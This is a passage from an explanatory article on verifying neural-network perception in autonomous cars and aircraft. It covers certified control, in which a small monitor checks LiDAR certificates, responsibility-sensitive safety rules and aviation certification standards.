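The last two results do not depend on an unproved assumption, unlike most hardness results about verification. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so no polynomial-time method can solve the version with a binary time limit, even if P = NP.

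The theorem has limited consequences for a landing aircraft. If a landing takes 1,000 steps, an engineer can join 1,000 copies of the system into one long network and ask an ordinary verification question about it. That question may be hard, but it is in the same complexity class as a question about a single pass. The theorem's construction also needs numbers of unlimited length, because each symbol on the tape takes up another digit, and a 32-bit number has room for only 16 symbols. Like the other worst-case results, the theorem does not show that any particular controller is hard to verify.

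Engineers often avoid the time limit by finding an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it enters. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the states in which it can still stop in time form an invariant, provided it brakes while it still can. To confirm that a set is an invariant, engineers only have to check one step from each state in it, however long the system will run. The undecidability result rules out a method that settles the question for every system, but engineers can choose a controller for which they already know an invariant.

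### Evidence that a small program can check

Contracts require engineers to bound the recogniser's errors before the car sets off. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking evidence during the drive instead. The main system, which may contain any number of neural networks, suggests an action, such as driving on at the same speed. It also supplies a certificate, which contains selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. A small program called the monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. Safety then depends on the monitor, the sensors and the low-level controls, but not on the neural networks.

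The design relies on a solution being easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. A monitor that interpreted the scene by itself would need complicated software. In snow, for example, the laser beams that a LiDAR uses to measure distances reflect off snowflakes. A simple monitor that ignored scattered reflections could miss a motorcycle, and one that treated them all as obstacles would brake for snow. In certified control, the main system filters out the snow and passes the remaining readings to the monitor.

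Each reading is evidence that a laser beam travelled unobstructed to the point it hit. The monitor checks that all the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, that they span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If no gap in a row of points is wider than 10 centimetres, an obstacle wider than that would have blocked at least one beam. If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out the branch's reflections, it creates a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate. In the full design, the sensor also digitally signs its readings so that the main system cannot add false ones.

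The monitor has 32 lines of code. The part of the system that produces the certificate has 2,162, even though it uses no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the specified checks. They also tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti and stopped it when the main system had wrongly filtered out the cables.

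Their geometric argument contains a small error. They claim that the certificate excludes any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than the spacing between rows of points plus the largest distance of a point from its row. But a point in the lower row can lie below its row while a point in the upper row lies above its own, so this distance has to count twice. With rows 10 centimetres apart and points up to 2 centimetres from their rows, an obstacle 13 centimetres high could fit between the points, although the stated limit is 12. Counting the distance twice repairs the proof. The team had used a logic engine to check the argument along a single line, where no such deviations occur.

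*Certified Control*, an earlier paper by the same team (Chow, Richmond and colleagues), shows how the evidence weakens with distance. At 3.7 metres, one setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, it rules out only those at least 90 centimetres wide, which includes a car but not a motorcycle or a pedestrian half a metre across. More readings would strengthen the evidence but make the certificate larger and the check slower.

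In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues (2021) extended the certificate to moving objects and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. The main system groups the laser points into objects, and the monitor checks that each object's points are close together and move at similar speeds. The monitor also checks for gaps in the scene, raised points that the main system has labelled as ground, and objects within stopping distance.

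One of the four scenarios that Guajardo and colleagues tested resembles the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. In that scenario, the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, which would have triggered emergency braking. The four scenarios illustrate how the checks work but cannot establish a failure rate. Guajardo and colleagues add that the checks do not yet allow for sensor noise, and that surfaces at a steep angle to the laser can cause false alarms.

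### Where only the picture has the answer

Certificates are much weaker for purely visual cues. Chow and colleagues tried them on lane markings. The main system supplies the camera image and two curves that are supposed to follow the markings. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and that the image contains bright lines or edges along them. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program, the monitor caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds.

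The monitor also rejected correct curves when the paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. False markings are more dangerous. Chow and colleagues discuss a video in which a Tesla nearly drove into a concrete barrier, apparently because its software had mistaken a strip of reflected sunlight for a lane marking. Their monitor would have rejected those curves, but it could have accepted curves based on a strip of light at a more plausible angle.

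Unlike a single pixel, which proves nothing without context, a single laser reading proves something about the space in front of the car. Lane markings also have meaning only by convention. Chow and colleagues therefore added laser readings to the certificate to show that the supposed markings lie on the ground. This check caught a raised strip of tape in a test with the model car, but the monitor had to rely on the main system's calculation of where the ground was.

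Distance measurements cannot show whether a traffic light is red or what a sign means. They can help protect pedestrians, because a braking system does not have to recognise a pedestrian if it can confirm that the road ahead is empty. This approach causes some needless braking, since a LiDAR certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The monitor will also intervene on an empty road if the main system fails to assemble a good certificate, and sudden braking on a motorway is itself a risk.

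### Provable safety under stated assumptions

David Manheim, who wrote the forum post on provably safe cars, proposed building a guarantee in layers. The lowest layer is an operating system with a formally verified core. Next come sensors with measured failure rates, and then a proof that the car obeys responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of mathematical driving rules. Jackson and colleagues summarise these rules as ensuring that no accident happens if everyone in traffic meets their responsibilities. A neural network could still drive the car, as long as a simple, verified program blocked any action that broke the rules.

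The rule for pedestrians requires the car to stay at least 50 centimetres away from the pedestrian, even if it keeps accelerating during its response time and only then brakes. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, has a response time of half a second, and can accelerate at 2 and brake at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 5.25 metres before it responds and another 12.1 metres while it brakes. With the 50-centimetre margin, it must keep about 18 metres from a pedestrian who is standing still. A program can easily check this, but only if the recogniser has reported the pedestrian.

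Manheim originally wrote that such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road might be slippery, that the software might misread the street layout, and that pedestrians do not follow the rules. Manheim changed the claim to say that the cars would not cause accidents, and listed exceptions such as pedestrians who jump in front of a car. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it is partly about blame, and a city that wants fewer injured pedestrians also cares about accidents that are not the car's fault.

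Another commenter doubted that the program that blocks unsafe actions could work, because it would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim conceded that this was the hardest part and involved unsolved problems, but thought that most of the rules amounted to simple limits on speed and distance. Certified control supports him for solid obstacles, where a very short program can check useful evidence. The commenter's objection still applies to traffic lights and signs, because the program would have to rely on the recogniser it is supposed to control.

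Tom Dietterich's objection that safety in an open world cannot be proved applies only to unfamiliar conditions. He considered quantifying a recogniser's uncertainty in familiar conditions a solved problem. The landing contract is open to his objection because it covers the range of light and sun angles that the team sampled, but includes nothing that would warn the aircraft of smoke over the runway.

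Dietterich proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink the assumptions. Certified control does well by this standard because it replaces the assumption that a neural network finds every obstacle with the assumptions that the laser readings are correct and that dangerous obstacles exceed a certain size. Dietterich added that an organisation has to keep a system safe after its release, and that budget cuts and staff turnover often threaten this more than any technical flaw.

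### What aviation certifiers ask for

In civil aviation, the certification authority decides which assumptions are acceptable. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong et al., 2020) describes the standards that applied at the time. Manufacturers had to document and justify that they had followed an accepted development process. The evidence consisted mainly of analyses, reviews and tests, and did not have to include a mathematical proof of correctness. If losing a function could cause a crash, the probability of losing it had to be below 10^−9 per flight hour, and the loss had to require at least three failures. For "hazardous" failures, the next category, the limits were 10^−7 and two failures.

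Boniol and colleagues apply these rules to a system that uses cameras to locate an aircraft on a taxiway. An undetected wrong position would be hazardous. One component tracks the aircraft's motion from image to image, and another recognises landmarks and obstacles. In their example, each is allowed at most one undetected wrong output per 10,000 hours, provided that no single cause can make both outputs wrong.

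Testing can confirm a target of one error in 10,000 hours, since the 3/n bound requires 30,000 hours without an error. If the two components fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour less than once in 100 million hours, which is better than the rules require. But both use images from the left camera, so the same glare could cause both to fail at once.

The software standard, DO-178C, is harder to meet. Requirements must be complete and explicit, and developers must be able to trace every line of code to one. Training produces millions of weights, none of which can be traced to a specific requirement. The standards also cover only hardware failures and software bugs, but a vision system can give a wrong answer without either, for instance when an image is overexposed. Boniol and colleagues concluded that most vision systems did not meet the standards, and proposed five certification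 objectives for vision. For cars, they cited research that found governments generally avoided binding rules so as not to slow development.

A perception contract could fill part of this gap in aviation. It gives the recogniser an explicit requirement that testers can check, such as a maximum error in metres at each distance from the runway. It does not help anyone trace the individual weights, so certifiers would still have to accept a test of the whole network instead of a justification for each part.
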